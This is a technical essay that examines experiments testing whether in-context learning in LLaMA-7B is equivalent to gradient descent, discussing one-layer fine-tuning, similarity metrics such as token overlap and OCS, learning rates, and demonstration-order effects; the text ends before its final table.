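There are also reasons to train weights outside attention. Dherin and colleagues locate the effect of a context in the MLP. Yu and colleagues, who fine-tuned using only forward passes, trained the attention weights and the MLP of their best layer separately. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, the untrained model scored 36.5. Training only attention raised this to 37.5, one more correct answer, while training only the MLP raised it to 62.5, close to the 64.4 from training the whole layer.

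On COPA, a multiple-choice test, the three kinds of training produced nearly the same scores (85, 86 and 87, compared with 81 for the untrained model). These results show that the choice of matrices within one layer can determine whether training achieves almost none of the gain or nearly all of it. They don't show that W_V in layer 18 is the wrong matrix, because they come from a layer near the bottom and from training without gradients.

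### Freezing the rest

Freezing a layer stops its weights from changing, but the layer still affects how the trained weights should change. Suppose the frozen layers above turn the trained layer's output z into −3z, and the final output should be higher. Then z has to decrease. A program that left out the factor −3 would increase z and make the loss worse.

In a transformer the same thing happens with vectors. Let h_k be the residual stream after layer k and f_k what the layer adds to it, so that h_k = h_{k−1} + f_k(h_{k−1}). The error signal δ_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to h_k. It passes down through one layer by

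δ_{k−1} = (I + J_k)ᵀ δ_k

where J_k contains the derivatives of f_k and depends on that layer's weights, frozen or not. When the signal reaches the trained layer, the gradient for one head's part of the value matrix is

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_Oᵀ δᵢ) hⱼᵀ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, hⱼ the vector for token j that enters the attention layer, W_O the head's part of the output matrix, and δᵢ the error signal at the attention output for token i. The forward pass through the layers below supplies hⱼ, and the backward pass through the layers above supplies δᵢ. The formula uses no error signal from below the trained layer, so the backward pass can stop there, and the computer can discard the lower layers' intermediate results.

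Training a later layer saves more computation. If running one layer forward takes one unit of computation, full fine-tuning of 32 layers takes 96 units per step by the earlier rule of thumb. Training W_V in layer 18 takes about 46 units (32 forward and 14 backward), and training it in layer 30 takes about 34.

An experimenter can save more computation when the training set is tiny. The layers below the trained one never change and every epoch uses the same demonstrations, so the experimenter can compute those layers' outputs in one pass and reuse them for all 200 epochs. After that pass, a training step takes about 29 units for layer 18 and 5 for layer 30.

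Measurements by Ogawa and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared adapters in half the layers with adapters in every layer. For RoBERTa, which has 12 layers, the speedup was about 1.1 when the selection included the first layers and almost 1.4 when it did not. The same count gives 1.33 for training only the top six, because adapters have so few weights that updating them takes almost no compute. For LLaMA 2-7B, the speedup was about 1.25 and the memory saving around 15%, even when the selection included early layers.

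### The loss

Shen and colleagues compute the loss only on the label, which makes sense for a classification task. If a headline has 40 tokens and its label has one, a loss over the whole text would have 40 terms for predicting the headline and one for predicting the label. However, a label-only loss leaves out whatever a prompted model learns from the headlines themselves, such as what kind of text to expect next.

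A more serious assumption is that training on LLaMA's loss changes the matrix in the same direction as a gradient step on the sub-model's loss. In von Oswald's construction, the sub-model has its own squared-error loss, and the layer computes the error W₀xᵢ − yᵢ internally. The one-layer run instead takes the error in LLaMA's next-token probabilities and backpropagates it through all the frozen layers above. The directions match only if the error signal reaching the trained layer resembles the sub-model's own error. No theory establishes that it does, so training could move even the right matrix in the wrong direction.

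Shen and colleagues divide the loss by the number of demonstrations when they define gradient descent, but the objective they write for the experiments is a plain sum. With a sum, the step grows with the number of demonstrations, so comparing one demonstration with eight also means comparing two step sizes, unless both runs are long enough to converge.

### The learning rate and the number of steps

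A small step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about

η ‖∇L‖²

and the squared length of the gradient is a sum over all the trained matrices. If the gradient were spread evenly over LLaMA's 224 matrices, training one of them would lower the loss by only 1/224 as much per step. Making up the difference would take a rate 224 times as high, while the highest rate in the protocol is 50 times the lowest. Shen and colleagues list the same four rates for full fine-tuning and mention no separate ones for W_V.

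A rate that suits the whole model may therefore leave a single matrix undertrained. This is an inference from arithmetic, not a measured effect. Real gradients are uneven, and 200 steps give a slow run time to catch up. Shen and colleagues chose 200 epochs to make sure training converged. Anyone repeating the experiment can check whether W_V is undertrained by looking at the final training loss. If it is still high, the run provides little evidence of where the sub-model is.

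The same learning rate can also have different effects in different layers. Doubling a layer's output matrix and halving its value matrix W_V leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it doubles both the gradient for W_V and the effect of any change to W_V on the layer's output. One step on W_V then changes the output four times as much as before.

The number of steps matters just as much. In the earlier worked example, where the right answer is 6, gradient descent on the single weight gives these predictions:

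| Learning rate | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.07 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 15 | 52 | diverges |

Suppose a transformer does contain this sub-model and takes one gradient descent step at a learning rate of 0.1 when it reads the demonstrations, so that it predicts 1.5. An experimenter who trains the right weight on the right data for 200 steps gets 6.0 at the same rate and 2.4 at the lowest rate. Because neither result matches 1.5, both could be mistaken for evidence that the transformer doesn't use gradient descent. A run at 0.01 would pass 1.5 between its eleventh and twelfth steps, but the experimenter would notice this only if they had saved the model during training.

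In von Oswald's linear construction, each layer performs one gradient step, so a 32-layer model could perform at most 32 steps, and only 16 to 20 by the end of the middle range. The protocol uses 200 steps. Long training makes the endpoint depend less on the learning rate (in the table, rates of 0.01 and 0.1 both end near 6), and it is closer to what people mean by fine-tuning. But it tests whether a prompt has the same effect as training to convergence, which is a different claim from the one the construction supports.

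The squared error in the toy example has a minimum at a finite weight, where training stops. Real labels add a further difficulty because the loss −log p keeps falling as p, the probability of the correct label, approaches 1. A long run therefore keeps making the model more confident about the examples it has already learned.

With four demonstrations, W_V has about 4.2 million weights per example, more than enough to memorise each one by some accidental feature. If the only sports headline mentions Monday, the trained matrix may associate Monday with sports. This overfitting can make the trained model behave differently from the prompted model, whether or not the prompted model uses gradient descent.

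### How 2026 layer studies tune and select

More recent layer studies use much more data and usually choose among several saved versions of the trained model. Yu and colleagues trained on up to 1,000 examples. Their forward-only runs took 10,000 steps and used the same four learning rates (from 1e-7 to 5e-6) for one layer as for the whole model. They saved the model every 2,000 steps and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. They argue that more favourable tuning can't explain their best layer's success, because the one-layer and whole-model runs had the same options.

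That is convincing for the best layer, but less so for the layers that hardly improved. Forward-only training estimates the gradient g by changing all the trained weights along a random vector z. For small changes, the estimate is about (z · g)z, and its average squared length is (d + 2)‖g‖², where d is the number of trained weights. When only one layer is trained, d is about 3% as large as for the whole model, so the estimate is much less noisy and a higher learning rate may be safe.

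Some of the weak layers might do better at learning rates above the shared maximum. Yu and colleagues tried larger random changes in an early, a middle and a late layer on WSC, and these didn't close the gap. But that didn't test higher learning rates, because the size of the random change affects how they measure the gradient, while the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights.

The full fine-tuning runs with ordinary gradients used three learning rates, from 1e-5 to 1e-4, and five epochs in batches of eight. The paper lists no separate rates for training one layer this way. With 1,000 examples, five epochs take 625 updates, about three times as many as in the LLaMA-7B protocol, but each example is used five times instead of 200. The run also ends before the first check at 2,000 steps, so only the final version is available.

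Ogawa and colleagues took their training settings for the language models from earlier work that had put adapters in every layer. This keeps the comparison simple, but settings that suit adapters in every layer may not suit adapters in half of them. They mostly took the all-layer scores from the earlier papers and ran only the half-layer versions themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA 2-7B scored 42.9 with standard adapters in every layer and 47.3 with adapters in half. Part of that difference could come from training in a different set-up.

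They also tested whether the half-layer version scored lower because it had fewer trained weights. On RoBERTa, doubling the size of the adapters in the selected layers restored the original number of trained weights, but the average score rose only from 84.70 to 84.79, compared with 87.2 for adapters in every layer. At least in this case, giving the chosen layers more weights didn't make up for having no adapters in the others.

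Choosing settings with validation data suits claim B, where the aim is to match a good fine-tuned model. For claim A, it brings in examples that the prompted model doesn't have. Yu and colleagues used between 100 and 500 labelled validation examples per task, whereas a model that reads eight headlines has only those eight. The version with the lowest validation loss may also not be the one closest to the prompted model. A better test of claim A would be to save the trained model after each of the first few dozen steps at every learning rate, pick the version closest to the prompted model on one set of inputs, and measure their agreement on another. If even that version disagreed with the prompted model, the cause would probably be the choice of weights, the loss or the theory itself, rather than the learning rate or the number of steps.

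## Comparing the trained model with the prompted model

For each new headline, the prompted model and the trained model each assign a probability to all of the roughly 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary. Claim A requires the two sets of probabilities to be identical. No real network will match exactly, so an experimenter has to measure the difference and decide how much is acceptable.

### Accuracy, overlap and cosine similarity

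*Position* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024), the conference version of the LLaMA study, used three measures. One is accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the correct label is the model's most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Many studies compare only the probabilities of the labels. Suppose a headline is about football, and a model gives "the" a probability of 0.30, "Sports" 0.25 and the other topics less than 0.10 each. *Position* counts this as wrong, although it would be correct if only the labels were compared.

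This kind of accuracy therefore requires the model both to tell the topics apart and to answer with one of a few particular words. A prompted model can get some of those words from its prompt, while a trained model has to learn them through changes to its weights.

Two models can also have the same accuracy but get different headlines right. Shen and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which all produce the same sorted list but work in different ways. Their other two measures compare each model's ten most probable tokens, which usually hold most of the probability. Because these measures still compare only outputs, they can show that two algorithms differ but not that they are the same.

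Token overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both models' top tens, divided by ten. If the models share seven tokens, the overlap is 0.7, regardless of the tokens' order or probabilities within each top ten.

Overlap cosine similarity (OCS) brings the probabilities in. If the models share n tokens, and p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities they give to a shared token t, then

OCS = Σ p₁(t) p₂(t) / √( Σ p₁(t)² · Σ p₂(t)² · (10 − n) )

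where all the sums run over the shared tokens. Without the factor (10 − n), this would be the ordinary cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are proportional. The extra factor is a penalty for the tokens that the models don't share. When they share all ten it would be zero, so Shen and colleagues replace it with 1.

Suppose the models share six tokens and give each of them the same probability. The cosine part is then 1, the penalty is √4 = 2, and the score is 0.5. The highest possible score for other numbers of shared tokens follows in the same way:

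| Shared tokens | Token overlap | Highest possible OCS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The scale is uneven. Going from one shared token to six raises the maximum by 0.17, while going from eight to nine raises it by 0.29. A tenth shared token adds nothing, because the divisor is 1 for both nine and ten. With no shared tokens, the formula gives 0/0, so the experimenter has to define this case as zero.

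When the two models' top-ten lists share only one token, the cosine part is always 1, even if one model gives that token a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01. The OCS can therefore be higher when the models disagree more. Suppose the prompted model gives "Sports" 0.9, while the trained model gives "Sports" 0.01 and "Business" 0.9. If "Business" is also in the prompted model's top ten, with a probability of 0.01, and the lists share no other tokens, the OCS is about 0.008. If "Business" isn't in the prompted model's top ten, "Sports" is the only shared token and the OCS rises to 0.33.

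The penalty also treats all unshared tokens alike, however improbable they are. In the earlier example, the six shared tokens might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 in both models, with 0.01 for each of the four tokens that the models don't share. An ordinary cosine over all the tokens, with unshared ones counted as zero in the other model, would be 0.999, but the OCS would still be 0.5. A middling OCS is therefore hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

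### The reference line

Shen and colleagues compute a baseline by giving the prompted model the same demonstrations in two different orders and measuring the overlap and the OCS between the two outputs. In the plots, this baseline is the line for in-context learning, and the trained models' scores against the prompted model appear alongside it. For accuracy, the line is the prompted model's accuracy.

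The line is a sensible baseline because the order of the headlines affects the prompted model's output, even though it is irrelevant to the task. A trained model shouldn't be expected to match the prompted model more closely than the prompted model matches itself when the headlines are reshuffled. A trained model below the line differs from the prompted model by more than reshuffling does. (The order effect is also a separate argument against the view that in-context learning is gradient descent.)

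A trained model could still score above the line. Suppose the outputs for two orders share six of their top ten tokens. The trained model's top ten could contain those six, two more from the first prompt's list and two more from the second's, so it would share eight tokens with each. Plain gradient descent on the whole batch doesn't depend on order, so if it captured the prompt's average effect, it might well score above the line. A score below the line is therefore more informative than it would be if the line were an upper limit.

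However, two reordered prompts contain the same words, use the same layout and run through the same weights, so they share more than the learning algorithm. If the prompt makes a capitalised word or one of its labels more likely, that will show up in both top tens. The trained model is given only the headline, without these cues. Part of the gap may therefore come from the prompt's wording rather than from how the model learns the task.

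Using different headlines in the two prompts would give a fairer reference for a trained model that has learned the task but not the particular examples. A lower reference would also help, the obvious choice being the original pretrained model without demonstrations.

### What happened in LLaMA-7B

The main comparison used AG News with four demonstrations. Shen and colleagues found a clear gap between the trained and prompted models on all three measures, whether they trained the whole model, W_V in a middle layer or W_V in a deep layer. They also report gaps on SST-2, CB and RTE for both kinds of one-layer training. In most datasets and settings, the prompted model was more accurate than the fully fine-tuned one and improved faster as the number of demonstrations grew.

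On average, the models with eight fully trained layers came closer to the prompted model than the one-layer runs did, and whole-model fine-tuning came closer still. If W_V in one of the sampled layers contained the hidden sub-model, and the training recipe were right, the one-layer run on that layer should have come closest. The averages show the opposite trend, but averaging over layers could hide one good layer among several bad ones.

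The trend has at least two explanations. In-context learning may involve changes spread over many layers, so that training more of them brings the model closer to the prompted one. Or the single matrices may have learned less at learning rates that suit the whole model. The eight-layer runs don't separate these explanations, because they trained more than the value matrices. Training W_V in all 32 layers at once would show whether spreading the change out matters more than the number of weights, since that is about 537 million weights, a third as many as in eight whole layers.

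With eight AG News demonstrations, the gap between whole-model fine-tuning and prompting stayed about the same across model sizes, from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) through GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion) to LLaMA-7B. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to LLaMA, but the comparison covers only one dataset and a fivefold range of sizes. It also doesn't show that the one-layer result holds for the other three models.

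Shen and colleagues also give accuracies for whole-model fine-tuning with a much larger training set. The table also includes the accuracy expected from choosing labels at random.

| Dataset | Random label | 8 demonstrations | 512 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CB | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| RTE | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

With eight examples, full fine-tuning hardly learned anything on three of the four datasets. On RTE it scored 0.36, worse than guessing between the two labels. A score this low is possible because the measure covers the whole vocabulary, so the model can answer with a word that isn't a label. For instance, a model would score 0.36 if it answered with a random label 72% of the time and with some other word the rest of the time.

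With 512 examples, the trained model reaches respectable accuracies, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to the prompted model's with far fewer examples. They couldn't give the prompted model 512 examples because LLaMA's context window is too small. At 40 tokens each, 512 headlines would take about 20,000 tokens, ten times LLaMA-7B's limit.

They conclude that a prompted model doesn't use its demonstrations the way gradient descent does. It may recognise the task from the examples and rely on what it learned in pretraining. That would explain why eight examples are enough, although the accuracy figures don't test this directly.

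### When there is only one demonstration

With a single demonstration, at least one of the trained variants matches the prompted model's accuracy on each of the four datasets. Someone who believes in the hidden sub-model could see this as a partial success. One demonstration is also in some ways the cleanest test, because there is no order to choose and no need to decide between summing and averaging the losses.

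The match is still weak evidence, because one labelled headline gives little information about a task with four topics. If the headline is about sports, a trained model may answer "Sports" to everything, and a prompted model may do the same by copying the only label it has seen. Both would then be right about 25% of the time on AG News, but for different reasons.

A match could also occur by chance, because three kinds of training (whole model, middle W_V and deep W_V) at four learning rates make twelve variants. Suppose each variant had an independent one-in-five chance of landing close enough to the prompted model's accuracy by luck. At least one variant would then match on a given dataset 93% of the time, and all four datasets would have at least one match, possibly from different variants, 75% of the time. Real variants aren't independent, so these figures are only an illustration, but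 they show why it matters whether the same variant matches on every dataset. A hidden sub-model has a fixed place in the network, so if the middle layer matches on one dataset and the deep layer on another, neither has behaved like the sub-model.

The other two measures should be more demanding here, but their reference line is uninformative with only one demonstration. A single demonstration can't be reordered, so the prompted model's overlap with itself is 1 by definition, and any difference puts the trained model below the line. Computing the line from prompts that each contain a different headline would avoid this.

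A stronger test would compare how the two models' predictions change across inputs, so that two models that answer "Sports" to everything would not pass by accident. In von Oswald's linear construction, a gradient step on one demonstration changes the prediction for a new input in proportion to how similar the two inputs are. A labelled sports headline should therefore shift the prediction for another sports headline a lot and for an unrelated headline very little. An experimenter could check whether the prompted and trained models show the same pattern over a few hundred headlines. In LLaMA, the sub-model's inputs would be internal vectors rather than headlines, so the experimenter would have to decide where to measure similarity.

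### Could poor training explain the gap?

Fine-tuning on eight examples produced bad classifiers, so their answers can't match those of a good one. Poor few-shot training could therefore account for the whole gap in accuracy.

Shen and colleagues attribute gradient descent's poor performance to overfitting when there are few examples. The loss can make this worse. For each training example, a gradient step raises the score of the correct label and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. A label missing from the demonstrations is therefore only pushed down, and the more plausible it was to begin with, the harder it is pushed. Labels will often be missing. If the experimenter draws four headlines at random from four equally common topics, there is only a 9% chance that all four topics are represented, and with eight headlines the chance is 62%. A prompted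 model that has seen "Sports" and "Business" might guess that "World" is also an option, but training on those examples makes the model less likely to predict "World".

Overlap and OCS can be low even when the trained model gets the answer right. After long training, the correct label may have a probability of 0.999, leaving 0.001 for all other tokens. The tokens ranked second to tenth then have almost no effect on the loss, so training barely constrains which tokens they are, but they make up 90% of the weight in token overlap. If a trained and a prompted model agree perfectly about the four topics but share no other top-ten tokens, the overlap is 0.4 and the OCS is at most 0.41.

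This only partly defends the claim that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. If reading eight headlines had the same effect as ordinary gradient descent on all the weights, the two should be equally accurate, but gradient descent was less accurate at all four learning rates tested, which spanned a factor of 50. This comparison doesn't depend on guessing where a sub-model is located, so the claim could still hold only with a different loss, a different number of steps or a variant of gradient descent that the study didn't cover. The accuracy gap is decent evidence against this version of the theory.

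The failure of the one-layer runs, which trained a matrix of 16.8 million weights for 200 steps on the whole network's loss, is little evidence of how a useful hidden sub-model would perform. Gradient descent on few examples works well when the model being trained is small and its inputs already separate the classes, which is roughly what such a sub-model would look like.

Two checks that need little compute would help show whether the models differ because of bad training or because they use different mechanisms. The first is to compute the overlap only on test inputs that both models classify correctly, and only over the label words. If the models still assign different probabilities to the wrong labels, one model's failure to learn the task can't be the only cause. The second is to compare the full output of the models trained on 512 examples with the prompted model's. The training data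 would no longer match, so this wouldn't test claim A, but it would show whether the gap in overlap closes when the gap in accuracy does. Shen and colleagues used the larger training set only to compare accuracy.

Most pairs of fully fine-tuned models had low overlap, except early in training. This also makes low overlap between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one hard to interpret. Even if reading the prompt were equivalent to one particular fine-tuning run, comparing the prompted model with a different run would amount to comparing two runs of gradient descent. That comparison should show low overlap, and the result would look like the gap in LLaMA.

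Shen and colleagues give the example of 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-4 and 200 epochs at 1e-5. The learning rate times the number of epochs is 0.002 in both cases, so the two runs should end with nearly the same weights if the steps are small enough. If pairs like this also disagree, the steps are too large, and finding the right run would take a much finer search than four learning rates. Shen and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a sign that fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour far more drastically than prompting does. Both readings can be true, but a test gives good evidence against gradient descent only if it can detect gradient descent when it is present.

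### What a few matrices can rule out

The one-layer runs tested only a few matrices because a full search was infeasible, and perfect training would not have removed that limit. Shen and colleagues conclude only that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". A rough calculation shows that the one-layer results should change anyone's view very little.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a single value matrix in LLaMA-7B contains a hidden sub-model, and considers all 32 layers equally likely. Suppose also, generously, that the runs covered all nine layers in the middle and deep ranges and would certainly have detected the right one. Failing to find it then lowers the probability from 50% to 42%. If the runs had only a 50% chance of detecting the right layer, because of the learning rate or the number of steps, the probability drops to 46%.

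The result would be much stronger evidence against the sub-model's existence if theory had firmly predicted that it would be in those nine layers. If there were an 80% chance that an existing sub-model was in one of them, and it was certain to be recognized there, the same failure would lower the probability that it exists to 17%. But the theory gives no such guidance about LLaMA, so the smaller changes in probability are more realistic.

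The construction also gives a reason to doubt that training one layer would be enough. In a network that takes several gradient steps, every attention layer recomputes the sub-model's error, and each layer's value matrix contains the starting weight W₀, so sixteen steps would need sixteen copies. Training W_V in one middle layer changes one copy but not the others, so the layers no longer train the same sub-model. Replacing W₀ throughout the network would require changing all the copies together.

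Chen et al. (2024), in *In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm*, propose another account of in-context learning, under which a single layer would not be enough. They show that in-context learning in one layer of linearised attention is equivalent to one gradient step on a specific dataset, without special assumptions about the weights. They observe that in-context learning across many layers resembles a greedy algorithm, which updates the weights layer by layer instead of adjusting them all to reduce one final loss. They also extend the theory to models such as LLaMA, in which tokens cannot attend to later ones.

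The single-layer result needs no special weights, so it shares a weakness with the rewriting by Dai and colleagues, which is that its dataset need not be the task's own inputs and labels. If the layer-by-layer picture is right, however, training one value matrix reproduces at most one of many updates, so it could fail in every layer of LLaMA without counting against the theory. The eight-layer runs wouldn't show whether the theory is right either, since they trained all eight layers together on the final loss.

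Some evidence suggests that the difference between a trained and a prompted model can come at least partly from the training procedure, as well as from the choice of weights. Deutch and colleagues designed a simple form of gradient descent that follows the order in which a network's layers run, and it significantly increased the trained model's similarity to in-context learning. Their scores compare the models' internals, so they aren't on the same scale as token overlap or OCS.

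## Where a simulated gradient step differs from reading a prompt

Training one layer could fail to match the prompted model even if the experimenters had picked the right matrix. A prompt presents the demonstrations in some order, and ordinary gradient descent ignores that order. Gradient descent also gives each layer an error signal from the layers above it, which a forward pass cannot do. Finally, gradient descent lowers the loss at LLaMA's output, while a sub-model hidden inside LLaMA would have its own loss.

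### The order of the demonstrations

Shen and colleagues use order to argue that in-context learning can't be gradient descent. Let A be any algorithm that takes the pretrained weights Θ₀ and an ordered list of demonstrations S and returns new weights A(S). If A is equivalent to in-context learning, then

M(Θ₀; S, x) = M(A(S); x)

for every S and every new input x. Now put the same demonstrations in two orders, S₁ and S₂. The equation holds for both, and subtracting one from the other gives

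M(Θ₀; S₁, x) − M(Θ₀; S₂, x) = M(A(S₁); x) − M(A(S₂); x)

The left side is the effect of reordering the prompt, and the right side is the effect of reordering the training data, so an equivalent algorithm must be exactly as order-sensitive as the prompted model.

Full-batch gradient descent sums the gradients of all the demonstrations before it changes any weights, so the order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the update. The right side is therefore zero, but the left side is nonzero in real models. The proof holds whichever weights A changes, so it covers a hidden sub-model anywhere in the network.

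Shen and colleagues also measured order sensitivity, using eight AG News demonstrations in 10 random orders (out of 40,320 possible). They recorded the probability of every token in the vocabulary for each order, then added up how much each token's probability varied across the 10 orders. They trained models with plain gradient descent, with Adam, and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch. In further runs they used batches of one, two and four demonstrations, so that order could affect the trained models too.

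The prompted LLaMA-7B was much more sensitive to order than any of the trained models, whether training covered the whole network or only a candidate sub-model. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results. The trained models became less sensitive as training went on.

This last finding suggests the comparison is a little unfair. Shen and colleagues checked the models every 20 epochs, and after 20 passes a model has probably fitted all eight headlines whatever their order, whereas a prompted model reads them only once. Dai and colleagues had already matched prompting more closely by taking one training step per demonstration, in the order of the prompt. Deutch and colleagues argue that training in sequence like this easily removes the mismatch.

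It does remove the contradiction in the proof, but the order effect may still be too small. For example, no single weight fits both of the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 2). If we train on them one at a time, starting from zero with learning rate η, the final weights for the two orders differ by 4η², while the weights themselves grow roughly in proportion to η. The final weights are 0.52 and 0.56 at a learning rate of 0.1, and 1.00 and 1.25 at 0.25. With small steps, order hardly matters compared with the choice of examples.

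In real models, the order of the demonstrations matters about as much as which demonstrations are chosen. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 10 sets of demonstrations in 10 orders each. On AG News with eight demonstrations, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.73 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.75 across different sets. Over all the datasets, the choice of demonstrations had only about 14% more effect than their order. For GPT-5 Nano, order had the larger effect. These results are hard to reconcile with a single pass of gradient descent in small steps, where order should have little effect.

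A hidden sub-model could be order-sensitive for another reason, though. LLaMA uses causal attention, in which no token attends to a later one. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out what this does to the linear-attention construction. The first demonstration corrects its label using only itself, the second uses both, and so on, so from the second layer onwards the leftover errors depend on who came first. For the two demonstrations above and a new input of 3, with the construction's learning rate at 0.1, the predictions are:

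| Method | (1, 2) first | (2, 2) first |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent, 1 step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Causal attention, 1 layer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Causal attention, 2 layers | 1.605 | 1.635 |
| Full-batch gradient descent, 32 steps | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Causal attention, 32 layers | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Causal attention, unlimited layers | 3 | 6 |

With one layer, causal attention still gives exactly one full-batch step. Dherin and colleagues get a similar result in a simplified linear setting, where the update from each demonstration starts from the initial weights, so the updates add up to one full-batch step. Ding and colleagues prove that with many layers, the construction approaches online gradient descent, which learns from one demonstration at a time. The step size is 1/‖x‖², so each step fits the latest demonstration exactly. When the inputs are single numbers, the last demonstration alone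 therefore determines the result, which is why the bottom row has 3 and 6.

So a transformer with the construction's exact weights and LLaMA's causal attention would fail the order test. The test rules out a sub-model trained by full-batch gradient descent over many layers, but the construction can't run that algorithm under causal attention anyway.

Ding and colleagues also found that the restriction lowers performance outside the linear setting. They trained 24-layer softmax transformers, with the same weights in every layer, on linear regression. The mean squared error was 0.19 with causal attention and 0.0086 when the demonstrations could all attend to each other. They also pretrained language models from the T5 family both ways. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the largest scored 30.5 with causal attention and 39.5 without the restriction. These experiments compare accuracy but don't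 measure the effect of demonstration order, so they don't show that language models run online gradient descent.

Least squares, nearest-neighbour classification and ideal Bayesian inference over independent examples also ignore order, so the theorem rules them out as exact equivalents of in-context learning, just as it does gradient descent. The order test gives no reason to prefer "skill recognition", at least in its ideal form, over gradient descent. It mostly shows that real transformers are not ideal versions of any of these methods.

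Its force comes from demanding equality for every input, so that even a tiny order effect is a refutation. Someone who claims only that in-context learning is approximately gradient descent has to say how large an effect is acceptable, and the size varies a lot. In the classification and regression tasks of *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), the standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the mean loss, small enough for that study to ignore order altogether. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that order effects stay small on non-reasoning tasks with many demonstrations, but grow with the number of demonstrations on reasoning tasks. (It used Qwen2.5-14B for the first kind of task and Qwen3-14B for the second, so part of the contrast could come from the models.)

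The claim that in-context learning approximates gradient descent is easier to defend than a claim that the two are identical, but it is less informative. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) finds that in-context learning behaves similarly to gradient descent and to nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on the same examples. If both are good approximations, a match with gradient descent doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

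### Error signals from the layers above

When LLaMA reads a prompt, the output of layer 18 depends only on layers 1 to 18. Deutch and colleagues call this layer causality. Backpropagation violates it, because the gradient for W_V in layer 18 also depends on layers 19 to 32.

Replacing the weights of layer 25 would not affect the prompted model's output at layer 18, but it would change the one-layer run's update to layer 18 and could reverse its direction. The two methods could therefore agree only if pretraining had happened to give the upper layers suitable weights.

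(When a model writes several tokens, each new token goes back in at the bottom, so some information from the upper layers does return. A one-token topic label leaves no room for this.)

This is a serious problem for the idea that in-context learning resembles gradient descent on the transformer's own weights, but not for the construction in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, where each layer computes the sub-model's error from numbers it already has. Deutch and colleagues point out that one line of research uses "gradient descent" to mean the gradient of a shallow function, such as a linear model, while the other means the gradient of the entire transformer. The one-layer run on LLaMA mixes the two, since it takes the location of the weights from the theory about shallow functions but computes the gradient through the transformer.

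A forward pass can carry out backpropagation for a smaller network. *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* constructs a transformer with (2N + 4)L layers that simulates L gradient steps on an N-layer network. LLaMA's 32 layers would be enough for four steps on a two-layer network or one step on a 14-layer network. But the transformer can't update its own layers this way, because layer 18 has finished computing before layer 19 starts.

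### Do prompting and fine-tuning change a model in the same way?

The best-known evidence that real models do something like gradient descent on their own weights comes from Dai and colleagues. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, because a prompt also affects attention by adding keys and values. They compared the fine-tuned model with the prompted one in four ways, using up to 32 demonstrations on six datasets.

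The first comparison was of predictions. Of the test predictions that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also got 86% right for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. These figures should be compared with the prompted model's overall accuracy, because a model that is usually right will be right on most of these inputs anyway. On SST-2, the smaller model with a prompt was right on 91.8% of the inputs that fine-tuning corrected and 92.7% of all inputs. On CB, it was right on 87.5% and 57.1% respectively, which is more impressive, but CB has only 56 validation examples.

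Next, they computed how prompting and fine-tuning each changed the attention output at the last token in every layer, relative to the original model without demonstrations. The cosine similarity between the two changes averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes.

The other two measures concerned attention. Within the new input, the prompted model's attention scores were more similar to the fine-tuned model's (0.44 and 0.43) than to the original model's (0.34 and 0.36). Prompting and fine-tuning also ranked the demonstration tokens in a somewhat similar order, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21.

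Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues compared attention outputs, which was to scale every output to length one before computing the changes. Suppose the original output is (1, 0, 0), the prompted output is (1, √3, 0) and the fine-tuned output is (1, 0, √3). The changes are perpendicular, so their similarity should be zero. After scaling, the changes become (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87), and their similarity is 0.25. Scaling can therefore give two unrelated changes a higher similarity than either reported average. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on the smaller model, leaving out the scaling lowered the average from 0.187 to 0.102.

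The attention measure now compares changes in attention scores instead of the scores themselves, which can be similar just because both models started from the same network.

As a control, they then ran the same comparison on models with random weights. These models can't learn in context, so any similarity must come from the architecture or the measure rather than a learned form of gradient descent. In a second control, they kept the pretrained embeddings and normalisation layers and left everything else untrained.

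Finally, they designed a kind of gradient descent that respects layer causality. Their method takes the frozen readout, U, which normally turns the last layer's output into token probabilities, applies it to the attention output h_ℓ of every layer ℓ, and trains on the sum of the losses:

L = Σ_ℓ −log p(next token | U(h_ℓ))

It treats the input to each layer as a constant, so no gradient passes from one layer to another. Each layer is in effect trained to predict the next token by itself. The weights change after every token of the demonstrations.

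These are averages over the five datasets for which Deutch and colleagues give all the scores:

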